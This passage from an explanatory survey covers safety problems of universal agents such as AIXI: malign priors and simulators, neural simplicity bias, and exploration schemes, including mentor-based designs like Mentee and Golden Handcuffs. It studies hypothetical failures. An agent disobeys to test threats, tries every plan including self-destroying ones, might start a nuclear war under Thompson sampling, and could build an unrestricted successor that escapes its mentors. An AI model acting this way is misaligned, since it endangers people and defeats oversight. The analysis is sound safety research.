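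The result that would bear most directly on simulators was still a conjecture. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability. Kosoy thinks a similar theorem may hold for physicalist agents in the same universe, because they don't favor their own viewpoints. If it does, an AI couldn't become convinced that it was in a simulation while the people around it, with the same evidence, rightly thought it wasn't.

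AIXI can't discover physicalism as one of its own hypotheses, because the hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's source code, and no finite program computes AIXI. Kosoy thinks an agent with a computer for experiments might discover physicalism if the computer could run a short version of the agent's code. The agent would then avoid some of the problems even if its designers hadn't built physicalism in.

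### Whether learners with limited computation inherit the problem

All these remedies change an ideal that nobody can run. Recent work finds that neural networks, which can be run in practice, are also biased toward simple hypotheses. But that bias alone would not give a network the malign-prior problem. The network would also have to contain or reason about simulators, and its forecasts would have to change as a result.

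Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied which functions a neural network with random parameters tends to compute before training. According to a March 2026 article also called *Solomonoff induction*, the probability of a function f was close to 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃(f) measures the length of a description of f after Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method. This preference for simple functions hardly depended on how Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters. They noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, with K̃ in place of K.

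The article questions how much such comparisons explain. Every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, because we can always give short codes to the sequences to which it assigns high probability. A predictor that assigned high probability to one telephone number everywhere would favour simplicity in this sense, with that number as the simplest string. So we learn little from knowing that a predictor has a simplicity bias until we know which measure of simplicity it uses.

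The finding is informative because the compression method is independent of the network, but the method also limits what the finding implies. Lempel–Ziv shortens data by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies. It can barely shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. The output of a simulated universe could also be nearly incompressible by this method. The malign-prior argument depends on short programs that run for a very long time, and a network's preference for repetitive functions is not evidence that it favors such programs.

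*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising a network's *norm*, a measure of the overall size of its weights, is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Training often includes a penalty that keeps the norm small. If the paper is right, this penalty brings trained networks closer to Solomonoff's ideal than Lempel–Ziv compression alone suggests. But training doesn't generally find the network with the smallest possible norm, so a theorem about the minimum may not describe the networks people use. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) studies networks whose weights can take only two values, and reports empirical support for the related view that learning is a form of compression.

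The mathematical link has also become closer. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) studies Bayesian learning in *singular* models, where many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Neural networks are one example. A model's complexity depends on its *learning coefficient* λ. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be much smaller.

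They construct a program that divides the space of parameters into cells and picks one at random according to the model's prior. It then prints data sampled from the model at the center of the cell, moving to smaller and smaller cells as it goes. The probability that it prints a given body of data is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that the Bayesian model gives to the data. This single program is one of those that the Solomonoff distribution includes, so by dominance

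−ln M(data) ≤ loss of the best parameters + λ ln n + smaller terms

where n is the number of data points. With a million data points, an ordinary model with 100 parameters has a λ of 50, and the second term is about 691. If the model were singular with a λ of 5, the term would be about 69, roughly the error bound for a 100-bit program. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues had already constructed a code for such models whose excess length grows with λ in the same way.

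The theorem shows that a Solomonoff predictor does almost as well as Bayesian learning in any such model, if the model is computable and meets some technical conditions. The converse doesn't follow, because Solomonoff's hypotheses include the network's but also strange worlds that the network's may lack. The theorem also concerns exact Bayesian averaging over all parameters, whereas ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters step by step.

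These results make it more plausible that trained networks resemble a simplicity prior, but they are not evidence of the failure, in which a network forecasts well until an important decision and then gives a skewed forecast because of what it has inferred about simulators. A network that does a trillion operations per forecast can't simulate a universe until life evolves, so it would have to reach conclusions about simulators by reasoning, as Kosoy expects a sufficiently intelligent learner to do. A network could more easily inherit untested threats, because they require no simulation and no theory of other worlds.

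## Keeping the broad prior and changing how the agent explores and chooses

An agent can test a threat without changing its prior by disobeying once. Any reward that follows refutes the threat. AIXI with a dogmatic prior never disobeys, because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) attribute this kind of failure to a Bayesian agent not exploring enough to lose the bias of its prior. If they are right, the agent can keep every computable world in its prior, and the error bounds that come with such a broad prior, as long as something makes it collect the missing evidence.

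More exploration can help with untested threats, which persist only because the agent has no evidence about them. It won't protect a predictor from simulators, whose programs fit all the evidence until the important decision, or make an unbounded sum of utilities converge.

### Learning to act well in every world

The usual goal for such an agent is *asymptotic optimality*. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every world of the class, its value approaches the highest value that any policy could still achieve from the agent's current position. The strong version requires the gap between these values to go to zero with probability one. The weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes if they take up a shrinking share of its time. Another version requires the expected gap to go to zero, which allows bad mistakes as long as they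 become less and less probable.

Occasional random actions aren't enough to reach any of these goals in every computable world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that if an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it can miss things that show up at longer and longer intervals. Suppose a door is open only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Even if the agent lives forever, the expected number of times it explores while the door is open is only ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

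### Optimism, sampling and curiosity

An *optimistic* agent picks the world in which it could do best, among those it hasn't ruled out, and acts as if it were there. Either the reward arrives or the agent rules that world out and picks another. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent disobeys at its first step if the harmless version of the world offers more for disobeying, however much weight the prior gives the threat.

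According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of worlds. In the class of all computable worlds, the simple rule gives no guidance, because every action leads to full reward forever in some unrefuted world.

One argument for optimism is that it has worked in the past. People who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions couldn't have known from the physics of their day that nothing terrible would happen, and science depended on their going ahead. However, this evidence is subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to count an experiment that had killed everyone.

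William Thompson proposed *Thompson sampling* in 1933 for problems like choosing between slot machines. The agent draws a world at random according to its current weights and follows the best policy for that world for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover most of the discounted reward. Then it draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's expected gap goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true world. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step goes to zero, under some conditions on how it discounts.

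Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to a threat and 1% to the same world without it. On average, it will take a hundred draws to pick the harmless version, and the agent will then disobey if that brings more reward. With the 459-step horizon from earlier, this takes about 46,000 steps. The same mechanism can also be dangerous. An agent that assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, say by destroying other dangerous technology, has a 5% chance of starting one at each draw. If no evidence changes the weights, the chance of a war within 20 draws is 64%.

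Thompson sampling can also explore when there is little to gain. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one slot machine always pays 0.999, one of a thousand others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with moderate discounting stays with the first machine and gives up about 1 unit of reward over a thousand pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and gives up about 500 units.

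The agent's gap also doesn't always settle at zero. In another of their examples, a path to a better reward may unlock at some unknown later step. The agent has to keep going back to check, however often it has found the path locked, and it gives up some reward each time.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes *knowledge-seeking agents*, which Laurent Orseau and others developed. These agents work like AIXI but seek information instead of reward. In one version, a percept's utility is how much it reduces the entropy of the agent's weights, which measures how uncertain the agent is about which world it is in. If a threat has 99% of the weight and its absence has 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The agent can remove this uncertainty with one act of disobedience but not by obeying, so it disobeys when it has nothing more informative to do. The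 threat of losing all reward doesn't deter it, but it might be deterred by the threat of a hell in which it could learn nothing more.

Such an agent doesn't try to earn reward, but its curiosity can be combined with AIXI. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp acts like AIXI until the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, then explores for one effective horizon. The threshold falls over time, but if the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so bursts of exploration become rare. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores at random, with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn.

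| Agent | Guarantee in all computable worlds | When it tests a threat with 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | Never, if obeying pays a little |
| Optimistic agent | None (weak optimality in a restricted set) | At once, if the harmless version offers more |
| Thompson sampling | Expected gap goes to zero | After about 100 draws on average |
| BayesExp | Average gap goes to zero, if the horizon grows slowly enough | Once its threshold falls below about 0.08 bits |
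| Inq | Gap goes to zero with probability one, if the horizon is bounded | At a random time, sooner if it expects to learn more |

It is still an open question whether any agent with an unbounded horizon could match Inq's guarantee.

### Experiments in a maze without traps

Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experiments on these variants of AIXI, in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent could move to a neighboring tile or stay where it was, and it observed only which neighboring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile held a dispenser, which looked like an empty tile but gave 100 points with 75% probability at each step. The agents usually planned six steps ahead, using 600 sampled futures, and Aslanides and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 runs.

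The agents had one of two priors. Under the narrow one, an agent knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was, so it had 100 hypotheses. Under the broad one, it was also unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often each gave a reward. AIXI did significantly better with the broad prior, because having more to learn kept it exploring for longer. But with either prior, it more or less stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it settled for a poor dispenser without having found a better one.

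Thompson sampling usually did worse than AIXI, despite its stronger guarantee. It drew a world, walked to the tile where the dispenser would be in that world, and waited there until the next draw, so it searched the maze slowly. If the tile was more than six steps away, the planner's horizon was too short to include the reward there. Thompson sampling needs less computation because it plans for one world at a time, and the performance gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per move and a horizon of ten steps.

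The information-seeking agent went past the dispenser and, in one run, had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. Two other knowledge-seekers, which got more utility from improbable percepts, stayed at the dispenser under the narrow prior because its random payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict.

The mazes were tiny and the planners planned only a short way ahead, so the scores are weak evidence about which method is best in general. They provide no evidence about safety, because the mazes had no traps and an agent that explored too much lost only some points.

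### The price of trying everything

Strong asymptotic optimality is dangerous in environments with traps because it requires an agent to try everything. Cohen and colleagues proved that whenever a recognisable situation keeps coming up, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of any finite length from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent pulls a certain lever ten times and then never again. There is a world that matches the real one until the eleventh pull and then gives full reward forever. This world is computable and fits everything the agent has seen. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world would have to become optimal in this one too, so it can't stop at ten pulls. The same argument applies to any other number of pulls.

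The proof assumes that the real world never offers a value close to the maximum, because an agent that could get such a value would have nothing better to look for. But Cohen and colleagues note that all known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

If one of the plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. If it keeps trying the plan, its chance of surviving forever is zero. It can survive only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this opportunity incapacitated, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that doesn't allow pens. They prove that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents.

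The world with the lucky eleventh pull is an imaginary imperative in which the agent reaches heaven if it obeys, rather than hell if it disobeys. A dogmatic prior makes an agent obey one threat of hell, but an agent required to be optimal in every computable world must act on every such chance of heaven, however little prior weight it has.

A disaster doesn't violate the guarantee, because the gap measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy from its current position, and in a trap all policies may be equally bad. Leike and colleagues had already conceded that their agent must explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure.

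AIXI can stop exploring, as in Orseau's good enough effect, and an example from Cohen and colleagues shows how it weighs the decision. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A lever gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with a prior probability of one half it never works. The agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9. Trying the lever at the start is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for always playing safe, so AIXI explores. Suppose it tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever never works is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

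102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so AIXI gives up on the lever. It may be missing a fortune, but Cohen and colleagues think that stopping is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a human or other mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee, like BoMAI, eventually matches its mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. They tested it in a maze like the earlier one, but with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, and it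 handed over control at about 7% of steps. The last three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's own actions can still be dangerous, because the proof shows only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor.

### Making the agent explore before it takes over

Another proposal is a forced learning phase. Before the agent makes its own decisions, its operators override its controls to make it take many different actions, including those it expects to end badly. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then see that nothing bad happens. Supporters argue that after a long enough phase, agents with different universal priors should agree, apart from those with absurd priors.

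Critics ask how anyone would know when the learning phase has been long enough. Suppose the prior puts a lot of weight on a world that looks exactly like ours but becomes wonderful if someone blows up the sun. No training that leaves the sun in place can rule out this hypothesis. The critics also doubt that the phase is needed. An agent with a good prior would already explore as much as it should, and training might not remove the dangerous hypotheses from a bad prior. A learning phase would be useful for a prior in between, one that reliably becomes good after a certain amount of forced exploration, but nobody in the exchange proposed one.

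Supporters reply that even if someone wrote down the right prior as a formula, the agent couldn't immediately work out everything the formula implies. It would start with a rough version and still need time to learn.

Setting a minimum rate of exploration has a similar problem. Suppose two physical theories fit all the data, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first is true. Say the future is worth 0.90 without the experiment, and 0.95 after it if the second theory is true. If the first theory has probability q, the experiment has an expected value of (1 − q) · 0.95, so it is worth running only if q is below about 5.3%. An exploration rate that ignores q can't be right both when q is 1% and when it is 50%, and because both theories fit the data, q depends on the choice of prior.

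Random exploration is fine in a video game, where the player can always start again. Cohen and colleagues compare the general problem of exploration to raising a child. Parents try to arrange the child's surroundings so that she can break an arm but not her neck, and hope she will know which unfamiliar things to avoid by the time she is on her own.

### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, an agent that keeps the universal prior but is pessimistic about anything new. The rewards it actually receives lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes worlds that give a large negative reward, −L. After a while the agent expects to go on receiving rewards near the top of the range it considers possible, so it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

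Most of the time the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current weights, as AIXI would. It hands control to a mentor in two cases:

- If the highest value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random moments, which become rarer over time, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while so that the agent can learn from the results.

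Suppose L is 99 and the agent sees a probability p of a permanent loss, meaning a reward of −99 at every step from now on. Even if it expects full reward otherwise, its value is only

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−99) = 1 − 100p

When p is 2%, this equals −1, and the mentor takes over. If the agent expects a reward of only 0.5 when things go well, a p of about 1.5% is enough.

These losses come from hell environments in the prior. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. The prior contains worlds that match the history so far but give a reward of −99 forever once the valve is open. If these worlds have enough weight, the agent's own policy won't open the valve, and if the valve opens anyway, a mentor takes over. If a mentor opens the valve and nothing terrible happens, that rules out those worlds. Worlds where the second or third opening is fatal remain, but they take more bits to describe.

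The safety theorem makes this precise with *stopping probability*, the probability that a random program, reading the history as it unfolds, halts at exactly the current moment. The moment a valve first opens has a high stopping probability because a short rule, "stop when the valve first opens", picks it out. When the stopping probability is above a threshold inversely proportional to L + 1, the agent's value is at most −1 and its own policy doesn't act.

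Now let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history, and K(E) the length of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor has done so. If L is larger still, it waits for more precedents. For example, if K(E) + C is 20 bits and L is 2^30, the first 37 occurrences all have to come from mentors.

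A larger L protects against more complicated events, but the agent may then need its mentors more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or below is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor and w is the true world's prior weight. In this table γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−100):

| L | Probability of permanent loss that always brings in a mentor | Longest event covered, K(E) + C | Limit on expected safety handovers |
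|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 3 bits | 62,000 |
| 99 | 2% | 6 bits | 690,000 |
| 999 | 0.2% | 9 bits | 6.9 million |
| 999,999 | 0.0002% | 19 bits | 6.9 billion |

Nineteen bits is very little for an event like "the agent has disabled its off switch", especially since C uses up some of them. C also depends on the reference machine, so the choice of machine still matters.

For any ε above zero, the expected number of steps at which the agent falls short of its best mentor by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), where T is the total number of steps, leaving aside mentors that it almost never consults. These steps are a shrinking share of the total, so the agent eventually matches or beats its mentors almost all the time.

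The proof uses a schedule in which a random handover starts with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. If γ is 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion. The explicit bound is also very loose. With one mentor, L at 99 and a true world of 100 bits, it excludes nothing until T is above 10^19. The agent may learn much faster than that, but there are no experiments yet to show it.

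The regret bound applies to any prior that gives the true world some weight w, even a dogmatic one. Putting most of the weight on a threat increases ln(1/w) but can't stop the agent from learning, because the mentors don't share its prior and may leave the path that the threat keeps the agent on.

The approach depends on mentors who are available whenever the agent's value drops and who never cause the catastrophe themselves, even from a situation that the agent or another mentor has created. This is less demanding than asking them to recognise every dangerous plan, since each mentor needs to know only one safe action. The mentors can be people or AI systems that people already trust, but Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the feasibility of such mentors still needs study.

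They list other limits. The agent isn't computable. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve a simple, valuable result that its mentors can't achieve first. It could also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

By assumption, the true world never gives a negative reward, so the worlds that give −L don't exist. The agent's caution is therefore an imaginary imperative that its designers want it to follow. With a dogmatic prior, the agent follows whatever policy someone wrote into the reference machine, to avoid an imagined hell. Ebtekar and Cohen use such a hell to make the agent wait for a precedent from someone it has reason to trust.

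### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Because some programs in the universal prior stop printing, the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than one. To calculate the value of a policy, the agent has to assume something about the missing probability. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter compare three interpretations:

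- **Death.** The agent's life ends there, and it receives no further reward.
- **Renormalisation.** The agent ignores programs that have stopped and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one.
- **Ignorance.** The program has simply failed to make a prediction, so anything might come next. The agent can then value a policy by a *Choquet integral*, which here means taking the lowest expected value among all the ways of filling in the missing probability.

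In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a chance of one half that the hypothesis predicts nothing from then on, including that step's reward. The discount factors are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. The value of always taking the risk depends on the interpretation:

| Assumption about the missing probability | Value of always taking the risk |
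|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 |
| Worst case, if the lowest possible reward is 1 | 4/3 |
| Renormalisation | 2 |
| Worst case, if the lowest possible reward is −99 | −65.3 |

The agent should play it safe if it treats silence as death and take the risk if it renormalises. If it assumes the worst case, the better choice depends on the lowest reward it considers possible. When that reward is 0, assuming the worst case gives the same value as treating silence as death, which may be why the difference is easy to miss in AIXI's usual setting.

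Under the death interpretation, death counts as a reward of 0, so an agent that expects only negative rewards would prefer to die. This is strange, because subtracting a constant from every reward seems like a mere change of scale. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's silence tends to coincide with the agent's death. Ignorance seems the more natural interpretation, since a program that prints nothing gives no prediction of what comes next. But they add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

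An agent with a trusted mentor has a practical reason to assume the worst, because it can hand over control when its forecasts fail. Ebtekar and Cohen normally count a missing reward as 0. They also describe a version whose hypotheses contain no negative rewards and which counts every missing reward as −L. In that version, the agent treats a program that stops predicting as just as bad as a hell environment.
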